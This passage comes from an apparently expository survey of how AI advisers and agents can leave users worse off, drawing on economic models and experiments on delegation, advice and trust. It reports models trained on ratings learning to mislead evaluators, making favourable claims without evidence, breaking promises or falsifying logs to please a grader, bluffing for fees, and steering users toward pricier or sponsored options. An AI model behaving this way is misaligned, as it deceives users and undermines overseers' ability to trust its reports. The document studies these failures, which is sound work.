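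A rater's trust can do just as much harm when a successful run leaves a silent log. In the paper's other example, the agent installs Python, which is worth 1 to the user, and may then try to install a second package, which works half the time. A quiet attempt leaves her with 3 on average, a fully documented one with 2.5 because she dislikes long logs, and skipping the package with 1. If the rater is 90 per cent sure that silence means success, skipping looks worth 5.5, so the agent learns to skip the package and let the rater assume it was installed. If the rater is only 10 per cent sure, the agent learns to document everything.

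These failures depend on the rater not knowing how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give ratings that were right on average. Good's theorem requires nearly the same knowledge and reasoning from a user who listens to an agent. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) traces both failures to the assumption, in ordinary training, that raters' beliefs about the agent's work are true.

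### What rating-trained models did to people's judgement

The model shows what training rewards but doesn't measure how strongly real systems respond. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then compared each with itself before this training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

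Training a question-answering model on general human preferences raised the share of its answers that evaluators accepted by 9.4 percentage points, and equivalent training of a programming model raised acceptance of its programs by 14.3 points. The share that was correct barely changed. Evaluators accepted 47 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 70 per cent afterwards. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote flawed programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write.

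With a different reward, based on ratings of this particular task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 43 to 58.5 per cent. Each question had only two possible answers, so with the trained model's advice they did worse than they would have by guessing at random. Random guessing is a low baseline, but the experiment had no comparison group that worked without a model.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, went further and measured users' payoffs. Their chatbot helps a shopper choose among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The shopper has one requirement, such as an 8K screen. Her payoff is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature. If the product has the feature, her payoff is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product earns her 1.

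Researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model, one on ratings given right after a shopping conversation and the other on ratings given after the rater had learned something about how the purchase turned out. A larger language model supplied the ratings. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the two versions.

| | Rated straight after the conversation | Rated after the outcome |
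|---|---|---|
| Shopper's satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shopper's satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers could always get 0 by buying nothing, so the first chatbot left them worse off on average than they could have been without any agent. At the end of the conversation, they rated their satisfaction about as high as the other group did. A developer looking only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

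The shop and the chatbot's prepared replies were artificial, and participants did not know how the chatbot had been trained to respond. A shopper who had known could have ignored the chatbot and kept her payoff of 0. The loss therefore comes from the combination of a reporting rule that makes products look better than they are and a user who believes the chatbot.

In a later paper, *Machine Bullshit*, the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product while keeping everything else the same. The table shows how often the chatbot claimed that the product had the feature the shopper wanted.

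| What the model knew | Before training on satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three conditions were equally common, so the model had evidence for 73 per cent of its favourable claims before the training and only 39 per cent afterwards. A shopper who ignored the claims would have put the chance that the model had favourable evidence at 33 per cent. Even a user who understood how the training had changed the model's reporting could therefore learn very little from a favourable claim.

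The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to separate multiple-choice questions. They found that the training had mainly weakened the connection between those beliefs and what the model told the shopper, rather than simply making it lose track of the facts. The study measures only what the agent says, and compares it with what the same model said before training. The models were released in 2023 and 2024, and the team fine-tuned them for satisfaction alone, so the size of the change is a poor guide to current commercial assistants.

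More recent work suggests that the result depends on what the model expects its grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement-learning run. The experimenters led each version to believe either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders demanded honesty, or the reverse. The early version broke an explicit promise 40 per cent of the time under one belief and 24 per cent under the other. The gap was much larger for the late version, which broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

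A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, showed the same pattern. So further training made the model more honest under one belief and less honest under the other. The experiment compares the model's conduct across beliefs and stages of training but does not calculate a user's loss.

### Models that know their interests differ from the user's

A conflict of interest can come from training, but a company can also write one into the agent's instructions. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Truthful AI Advisors* by putting language models in the role of the Crawford–Sobel agent. Each prompt gave the model a state between 0 and 1, the bias b and both parties' payoffs, and asked for one message to the user. The study covers 39,569 messages from eight models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

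Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that a biased agent will reveal only an interval containing the state, but the models reported the state plus their bias, b. With b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum, and with no bias the models reported the state itself.

The next table compares the messages with the most informative equilibrium. The information scores run from 0, for messages that reveal nothing, to 1, for messages that reveal the state. They exclude Llama-3.3-70B, whose output too often broke the required format. The last two columns show the user's loss, calculated with the formulas given earlier. With no agent, that loss is 0.083.

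| Bias b | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages | User's loss in equilibrium | User's loss if she believes the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.035 | 0.014 |

A user who knows b can subtract it from the agent's number and recover the state almost exactly. A user who takes the number at face value overshoots by b every time, just as if she had delegated the decision to the agent. She still does better than in equilibrium. A user who knows only that b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.12 can subtract 0.06 and lose about 0.004.

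This is good for the user, but it is weaker evidence of honesty than it may seem, because the messages fit both a transparent adviser and one trying to exploit a trusting user. The study scores messages with a statistical reader that has learned what each number means from many pairs of messages and states. With such a reader, the agent gains nothing by exaggerating, and reporting intervals would leave it worse off than revealing the state does. If the reader instead believed every number, the agent could get exactly the amount it wanted by adding b.

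Telling a model to maximize its own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference to how much it revealed. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the stronger models can give the strategic answer but don't do so unless prompted. They add that their experiment can't show what the models would do when vagueness is rewarded. In the Confidence Game, where a false report could win the agent a fee, a model bluffed on more than half of the hard tasks.

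### Agents that earn a commission

A travel site's assistant has a more familiar conflict of interest, because some hotels and airlines pay the site more than others. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to audit such an assistant. One language model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes a message recommending a trip, under instructions to maximize the site's commission. A second model plays the traveller, reads the message and rates how well the trip seems to fit, how risky it is, how much she trusts the message and how urgent it feels.

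Under a fixed formula, the traveller then accepts if the trip's value minus its price, plus a small adjustment based on these ratings, passes her threshold. To isolate the effect of the message, Liu has the same traveller judge the same trip again after reading a bare statement of its price, extras and commission rate.

In 143 such pairs, the commission message raised the acceptance rate by 7.7 percentage points when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model played the traveller. It turned twelve refusals into acceptances and one acceptance into a refusal. With a Llama model as the traveller, the increase was 3.5 points, from five changed decisions, which is too few to rule out chance. In a larger sample of 270 pairs, the increase was 3.0 points and statistically significant.

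The size of these effects depends on how Liu chose the cases. All were close to the traveller's threshold, since a message can't change a decision that is already clear. The adjustment was also capped at 5 per cent of the traveller's budget, so the message could change only close decisions.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the commission from that of ordinary salesmanship. The same model wrote messages when instructed to serve the traveller, but Liu did not use them in this test. Some of the increase may therefore come from replacing a bare list of facts with friendly prose. The agent was also not a very determined seller, since Liu's classifier labelled 56 per cent of its replies as hedging or declining to recommend anything.

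This comparison is with a plainer message about the same trip rather than with having no agent, and it measures simulated acceptance rather than a payoff. Liu also cites two experiments with real people by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 participants chose e-books. The experimenters had labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored in their records. Participants using a conventional search page chose a sponsored book 22 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The figure was 61 per cent for those steered by a language model, most of whom did not notice the steering.

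A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so sponsorship didn't indicate which book a reader would like. Steering readers toward those books harms the ones who could have found a better book by searching, but makes little difference to those who mainly picked at random. The percentages alone don't show which kind of reader was more common.

### Agents that charge their own theory of the user

An agent can steer its user towards higher prices even if no seller pays it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to a synthetic user's profile or email and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes in computer science. Within each domain, every user had the same 200 options at the same prices. The requests contained no hint of the user's income, and nobody instructed the agents to take wealth into account.

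In about 325,000 runs, eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The table shows how much more, on average, the recommended options cost for users with high net worth than for users in financial trouble when the agent could look up the user's full profile.

| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
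| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

The two models with the smallest gaps had them for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30 per cent of runs, while GPT-5-nano looked them up but made little use of what it found.

Priyanshu and colleagues compared agents that had access to a user's personal data with the same agents given no information about the user. Access to the data raised the price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poorer ones. The study measured recommended prices but not satisfaction, so it does not show that wealthy users were worse off. Someone with more money may well want a better seat, and an agent that guesses this correctly has helped her.

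The case is clearer when the user asks for the cheapest option. When users did so, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights costing $336 on average to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The cheapest flight available cost $91. A wealthy user who does want the cheapest flight is therefore $208 worse off, on average, than if the agent had taken her for a poorer one. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20, so they mostly followed the instruction.

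This is a problem of private information because the user doesn't see the 200 options. Priyanshu and colleagues found that the models rarely mentioned a cheaper flight or the reason for passing over it. A user who asks for the cheapest flight and receives a list of $336 flights has little reason to suspect that the list is wrong. When the user named a maximum price instead, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it infers the user can comfortably afford, while a specific price can't be interpreted that way.

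Hiding data from the agent had uneven effects. Blocking the user's financial details cut the flight gap to between −$1 and $17 for the capable models tested. But blocking only employment details raised Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap from $284 to $317 a month, because the agent relied more on the remaining financial data.

Reading more of the user's email did not always widen the gap. When agents could see only the subject lines, no model showed a significant gap. After opening two emails, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights to wealthy users that cost $248 more, but the gap fell to $59 when it had the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, probably because it opened the emails about money first. In 97 per cent of runs limited to two emails, it opened the two about money, whereas in the full inbox those two were among many others.

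### Leaving things out for no reason

In the shopping and travel studies, the slant benefited someone or at least raised a score. Agents also omit facts when nobody gains. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service agents in *Thinking Is Not Telling*. The agents had to write private notes before each step. Developers often add this thinking step to make agents more careful. The user, played by another language model, never saw the notes.

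In one retail task, the user wanted to return some items and cancel a garden hose from an order that had not yet shipped. The shop's system can cancel only whole orders. Without the thinking step, GPT-4o explained this, and the user decided to keep the order. With the thinking step, the same model wrote a note to confirm the refund method and the reason for cancelling, then asked the user to confirm both. The user agreed without being told that this would cancel the whole order.

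The agent had planned its own next step and overlooked what the user needed for hers. It was not concealing a conclusion it had reached, since its note doesn't mention the rule either. The user could ask about the rule only if she suspected there was one.

Li and colleagues compared agents with and without the thinking step across five models and three kinds of task. They measured whether the task ended successfully, which is closer to the user's payoff than a score for what the agent said, although the users were simulated. With the thinking step, the success rate was lower in ten of the fifteen combinations of model and task and higher in five. The table gives examples of both.

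| Agent and task | Without private thinking | With private thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 73.3% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o, airline | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 50.7% | 42.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1, airline | 44.0% | 52.0% |

The researchers tested how far omissions caused the failures. They took failed conversations by thinking agents and matched each with a successful conversation about the same task by an agent without the thinking step. They then went back to the last point in the failed conversation when the user could still have changed the outcome, added what the successful agent had disclosed to the agent's message, and let the conversation continue. The failed agents had most often left out corrections of something the user had wrong and rules that limited what she could do.

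When the researchers added the missing information to the message, the agent's first change to the order or booking was right in 11.7 per cent of the cases where it had been wrong, compared with 6.1 per cent when they only made the message longer. The effect on the final result was much smaller, as 20.3 per cent of the failed conversations now succeeded, compared with 19.0 per cent for the longer message. Many of those recoveries would probably have happened on any second attempt. Missing information therefore explains some of the wrong actions, but most of the failures must have had other causes or needed more than one correction.

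Copying the failed agent's private notes into its message helped no more than adding padding, as expected if the notes lacked the same facts as the message. Copying in notes from a successful run by a thinking agent helped more, correcting the first action in 16.4 per cent of cases.

Li and colleagues also told the agents at the start to disclose relevant facts, rules, options and consequences before asking the user to decide. With the thinking step in place, this instruction raised GPT-4o's overall success rate from 52.3 to 57.6 per cent, almost the 57.8 per cent it had achieved without private thinking. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate rose from 59.2 to 62.6 per cent, still below the 64.6 per cent it had achieved without private thinking. On airline tasks, GPT-4o did considerably better with the instruction, but DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse.

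## How users lose by misreading honest advice

An agent that honestly reports everything it knows can still leave its user worse off. Good's theorem holds only if she updates her beliefs correctly, and people often don't. The agent in this section earns no fee by overstating its confidence, and its user listens to what it tells her. Her mistake is in how she combines its report with what she already knows, or in how she judges the agent's quality.

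### Counting the same evidence twice

In the two-state example, with payoffs of 2 and 4, the user takes action 1 only if she thinks the probability of state 1 is above 2/3. Suppose she has read a review that names the right state 60 per cent of the time. Even when it names state 1, the probability of state 1 is only 0.6, so she always takes action 2 and expects a payoff of 2.

She now consults an agent that has read the same review and nothing else. When the review names state 1, the agent honestly reports a 60 per cent chance of state 1. She multiplies the odds, which would be right if the agent had evidence of its own, and gets 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69 per cent. She therefore takes action 1. But the probability is still 60 per cent, so action 1 is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her, while action 2 would have been worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The review names state 1 half the time,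 so her expected payoff falls from 2 to 1.8.

A user who treats two sources as independent when they share evidence counts the shared evidence twice and becomes too sure of her conclusion. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

That agent knew no more than she did, but an agent that knows more can do the same harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a user who has to estimate a number, such as the value of a house, and whose loss is the square of her error. She and the agent each average a set of equally reliable clues, and some clues may be in both sets.

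Suppose a user's expected loss is 1 if she relies only on her general knowledge of house prices, and five clues reduce it to 0.5. The agent has the same five clues and a sixth, and it honestly reports the average of all six. If she gave each clue the same weight, her expected loss would fall to 0.455. Instead she thinks she has eleven separate clues and that her expected loss is only 0.313. It is actually 0.508, slightly more than the 0.5 she would have without the agent, because she gives the five shared clues double weight and her general knowledge too little.

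The table uses their formulas to show what happens as the agent learns more. Without an agent, her loss is always 0.5.

| Clues the agent has, including her five | Loss if she counts shared clues twice | Loss she expects | Loss if she uses the advice correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.508 | 0.313 | 0.455 |
| 7 | 0.467 | 0.294 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
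| 20 | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.200 |

With seven or more clues, the agent's extra knowledge outweighs her mistake, and she does better than she would alone. She would do better still by letting the agent decide, because it knows everything she knows. The last column shows the loss from the agent's estimate.

The user's loss depends heavily on whether the agent has evidence she lacks. If the agent had five clues of its own instead of the same five she has, she would be right to treat the two sources as independent, and her loss would be 0.333.

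### The value of advice and the cost of misusing it

Amin and colleagues split the effect of advice into two parts:

gain from advice = value of the advice if used optimally − cost of misusing it

Advice lowers a user's performance exactly when the loss from misusing it is greater than its value. The value is the amount by which the advice would reduce the loss of an ideal user, who combines it perfectly with her own information. With squared errors, the loss from misuse is the average squared distance between the actual user's decision and the ideal user's. For the agent with six clues, the value is 0.045 and the loss from misuse is 0.053, so the advice leaves the user worse off by 0.008.

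For correlation neglect, this condition depends on λ, the share of the agent's clues that the user already has. If λ is below one half, the advice always helps her. If λ is above one half, it helps only if the number of clues the agent has exceeds

(clues her general knowledge is worth + clues she has) × (2λ − 1)

In the house example, her general knowledge is worth five clues. An agent with six clues, five of them shared, would need more than 10 × 2/3, or about 6.7 clues, so six is too few. An agent with seven clues needs only about 4.3, because the overlap is smaller.

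The most harmful adviser is therefore a fairly weak one that has mostly read what the user has read. Amin and colleagues argue that newer models may not reduce this overlap, because when a model draws more clues from the same pool, the share that the user already has stays roughly the same. The extra knowledge eventually makes the advice useful, but at some point the agent does better alone than the user does with its advice. If 45 per cent of the agent's clues are shared, for example, this happens once it has about one and a half times as many clues as she does. A user who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the agent alone, because she could always add the clues that only she has.

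Another of their examples shows why it matters whether two sources are independent. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an agent each flag 70 per cent of the patients who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 per cent, but independent flags from both raise it to 83 per cent. If the agent always flags the same patients as the doctor, because both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, its flag adds no information. A doctor who treats it as an independent second opinion will put the probability of disease at 83 per cent when it is still 6.5 per cent.

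### Radiologists with an AI that beats most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how professionals combine such evidence. They first reported the experiment in 2023. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists assessed the same patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it received only the image.

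Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each assessment with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's assessment with the AI's was more accurate than either alone, so the AI's predictions would have helped a radiologist who used them well.

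When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, but their accuracy did not improve. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought their assessments 4 per cent closer to the specialists' opinion.

Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions improved assessments when they indicated with confidence that a condition was absent, but made assessments worse when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that the condition was absent. Someone who updated correctly on the predictions would not, on average, have done worse with them in any of these groups.

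Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist's final belief, measured in log-odds, is a weighted sum of her own evidence and the AI's. The model fit the data best when it included two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, and they treated it as independent of theirs even though both came from the same X-ray.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm. A radiologist who makes only that mistake still moves her belief in the right direction, just not far enough, so whenever the prediction changes her decision, it changes it for the better. Double counting can move her belief too far, which can lead her to a worse decision. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct the underweighting but could make the double counting worse.

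Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. About 60 per cent of the radiologists had used AI tools in their work before. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. The classifier gave only a probability for each condition. An agent that also listed the features behind its prediction might help a radiologist notice the overlap, but the experiment did not test this.

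### Better than alone, worse than the agent

Radiologists gained nothing from AI advice on average, but most users in experiments do gain from it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In the table, an effect of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation, and a positive number means the combination did better than the baseline.

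| Experiments | Baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | The better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| Those where people were better than the AI | People alone | +0.46 |
| Those where the AI was better than people | AI alone | −0.54 |

The average user therefore did better with the AI than without it. But when the AI was the better decision-maker, she would have done better still by letting it decide.

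Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same kind of interface for both. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task themselves. If so, the users who most need an agent's help are also the least able to judge when to accept it.

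People working with an AI did worst, relative to the better of the two working alone, when they had to choose among fixed options. For tasks such as writing or making images, the estimated effect of working together was a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 measurements, this could be due to chance. Showing users the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a later reanalysis of the same studies, found that most of the experiments lacked features that would help participants learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. Where participants did get this feedback, human–AI combinations tended to do somewhat better. Explanations were associated with gains over the better of the human or AI alone when participants also had feedback, and with losses when they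 didn't. An explanation may make advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right, and only feedback lets a user find out whether it was. But the studies being compared differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that feedback was the cause.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a case in which combining human and AI judgments did work. Across more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written medical cases, groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone. People and models tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out. This is the low-overlap case in Amin and colleagues' model, where a second opinion adds information the first one lacked.

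### Expecting the agent to choose as she would

A user can also be wrong about the agent itself. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people in January 2025 to make decisions about money, such as how much to bet or give away. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user in the same situations, and earned a bonus if they were close. The chatbot, GPT-4o, had no information about the user's tastes.

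| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | The AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, at poor odds of winning | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, at even odds of winning | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In every problem, the average prediction of the AI's choice was far closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also expected the AI to share their own tastes. In eight of the nine problems they had faced themselves, participants who chose a number ten higher than others did predicted a number about four to five higher for the AI. People with more experience of AI systems were no better at predicting its choices.

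He and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much such mistakes could hurt a user. She can act on her general knowledge, with an expected loss of 1, or pay to learn the details of her situation and then choose perfectly. She can also delegate to an agent whose choice is always off by b, which gives a loss of b². She misjudges the agent if, for example, she notices only half of its bias.

If b is 2.1, she thinks it is 1.05 and expects a loss of 1.10 from delegating, so she never does. If b is 1.9, she expects a loss of 0.90, and she delegates whenever learning the details would mean a larger loss. Her actual loss is then 3.61, though without the agent it would have been at most 1. The better-aligned agent leaves her worse off because its b is just low enough for her to delegate.

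A user can lose in a similar way by expecting the agent to share her tastes. Suppose the agent always does what suits the average person, but a user whose tastes differ from the average by 1.6 believes its choice will move 40 per cent of the way from the average towards her tastes. She expects a loss of (0.6 × 1.6)² = 0.92 from delegating, so she delegates when learning the details is hard, and loses 2.56. A user with slightly more unusual tastes, differing from the average by 1.7, expects a loss of 1.04, so she keeps the decision and never loses more than 1.

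The experiment measured people's predictions, so these losses come only from the theoretical model. GPT-4o is also an old system, and a current agent that knows its user well may make choices much closer to the user's own. He and colleagues think users' tendency to project their own tastes onto an agent is more likely to persist, because people with different tastes made different predictions about the same agent, and they can't all have been right.

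### When good and bad systems look alike

In a market with many AI systems, a user also has to judge which to trust. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 participants 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Each right answer earned 30 coins, and participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right.

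Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. The researchers expected participants to be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own. The next table gives the chance that a system is right if a participant picks it at random, either from all ten or from those with a high label. The share of decisions delegated is the average for participants with and without labels.

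| Bad systems out of ten | Right if chosen from all ten | Right if chosen by label | Decisions delegated | Extra coins per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8 (not significant) |

With nine bad systems, someone who is right 55 per cent of the time should never delegate, with or without labels. Participants still delegated a third of their decisions. At that level of skill, each decision they delegated without a label cost them about 10 coins on average, compared with having no AI systems. With three bad systems, they should have delegated every decision, but they made 40 per cent of them themselves.

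Participants overestimated how common bad systems were when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve much over the 30 decisions, even though participants saw every result. The systems changed after each decision, so participants could learn about the market as a whole but not about any particular system.

The accuracy labels changed which systems people chose but did not significantly change how often they delegated. With six bad systems, the labels should also have affected whether people delegated, because they raised the chance of a right answer from 45 to 65 per cent. Participants with labels earned more because they picked fewer bad systems, but they were no better at deciding when to delegate. Even so, the labels almost made up for doubling the number of bad systems from three to six.

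### Refusing help that works

A user who ignores good advice makes the opposite mistake. If nobody else reacts to her agent, she then gets the same payoff as she would without one, so she loses at most what she would have gained by following the advice.

Users can still lose a lot by refusing to delegate. Erlei and colleagues showed another 30 participants everything about the systems, including which one of the ten was good. Delegating to it every time would have earned 810 coins on average. The participants delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions and earned 147 coins less, which is roughly what they would lose if they were right half the time on the decisions they kept. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

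The case for delegating is weaker in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a bargaining experiment in which 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values, and took turns proposing swaps that the others could accept or decline. Everyone played three games, each with optional help from the same language model in a different role. An Advisor recommended a move, a Coach commented on the player's own plan, and a Delegate moved for the player, who could not change or veto its choice.

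| Help available | Group's gain, as a share of the maximum | Players who would choose it for another game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 21% |
| Advisor | 54% | 44% |
| Coach | 56% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62% | 19% |

Players liked the Advisor best, but groups with an Advisor gained no more than groups with no help. Players changed about 30 per cent of the Advisor's recommended offers before sending them. With the Coach, they kept their original offer about 70 per cent of the time. The Delegate proposed larger and less even swaps, which created more value for both sides. Zhu and colleagues think that players with the other kinds of help edited or ignored such offers.

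The evidence that these players did worse for the sake of feeling in control is weak. The figure for groups without help comes from an earlier experiment, and the Delegate's advantage over those groups is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The instructions also left out how well the model played, so players had little reason to hand over their moves to it.

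Refusing the Delegate may not have hurt a player, either. In games where it was available, players who never used it to make offers gained 21.8 per cent of the maximum on average, compared with 20.1 per cent for those who did and 17.9 per cent for players in the earlier experiment. Players chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in skill, and none of these differences is firmly established. But if the pattern is real, about half of the benefit of delegating went to people who didn't delegate, because they received better offers from those who did. It could then be sensible for a player to control her own moves and hope that the others delegate.

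## Measures that protect the user, and where each one fails

A user who refuses an agent gets the same payoff she would have had without it, but gives up whatever it could have added. Other measures are meant to keep some of that gain. She can limit what the agent knows, such as by filtering its observations or letting it single out only rare groups. If other people react to her agent, she can commit to not consulting it. She can also limit its choices, test it, demand proof, make it compete with rivals or find out who pays it. Each measure addresses a particular way the agent can leave her worse off, and each can backfire.

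### A cap on what the agent may choose

A limit on an agent's choices, such as a spending limit, gives the user back part of the control she loses by delegating.

In the Crawford–Sobel model, the agent wants b more than the user's best amount, θ. Suppose the user forbids any amount above a cap k. The agent then chooses θ + b when that is allowed and k otherwise. The best cap is the amount the user would choose if she knew only that the cap was binding. The cap binds when θ is between k − b and 1, so she would choose the middle of that range, (1 + k − b)/2. Setting this equal to k gives k = 1 − b.

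With this cap, the agent gets its way in states below 1 − 2b, and the user loses b² there. In the remaining states, the cap is too high or too low by at most b, and her average loss is b²/3. Altogether,

loss = (1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with no limit | Loss from the best advice | Loss with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
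| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.065 | 0.123 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

An agent with a bias of 0.35 has nothing useful to tell the user, and letting it choose freely would leave her worse off than having no agent. If its choices are capped at 0.65, she still gains from using it. The gain disappears only when the bias reaches 0.5. The cap is then also 0.5, and the agent always chooses it, which is what she would have chosen without the agent.

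Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Holmström with proving in 1977 that no other set of permitted amounts does better than a simple range in this setting. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias vary with the state. They found that a simple range is still best unless the bias depends strongly on the state, in which case the user should permit only two amounts. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, extended the analysis to more general problems and showed that a range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the user's.

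The user needs to know the agent's bias, b, to choose the best cap. If she expects a bias of 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but the bias is really 0.5, she loses 0.142, far more than she would with no agent. A cap at 1/2 is safe against any upward bias, because the agent then departs from 1/2 only when it wants less than that, and in those states she wants even less. But this cap is stricter than necessary if the agent is nearly aligned. With b = 0.1, she loses 0.046, compared with 0.009 under a cap of 0.9. A cap also doesn't restrain an agent that wants too little, so the user needs a floor in that case.

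Limits can also discourage an agent from learning the state if learning it takes work, because an agent with little freedom gains little from knowing more. Ball and Gao show that in this case the best limits often rule out a range of amounts in the middle, around the one the agent would choose if it had learned nothing.

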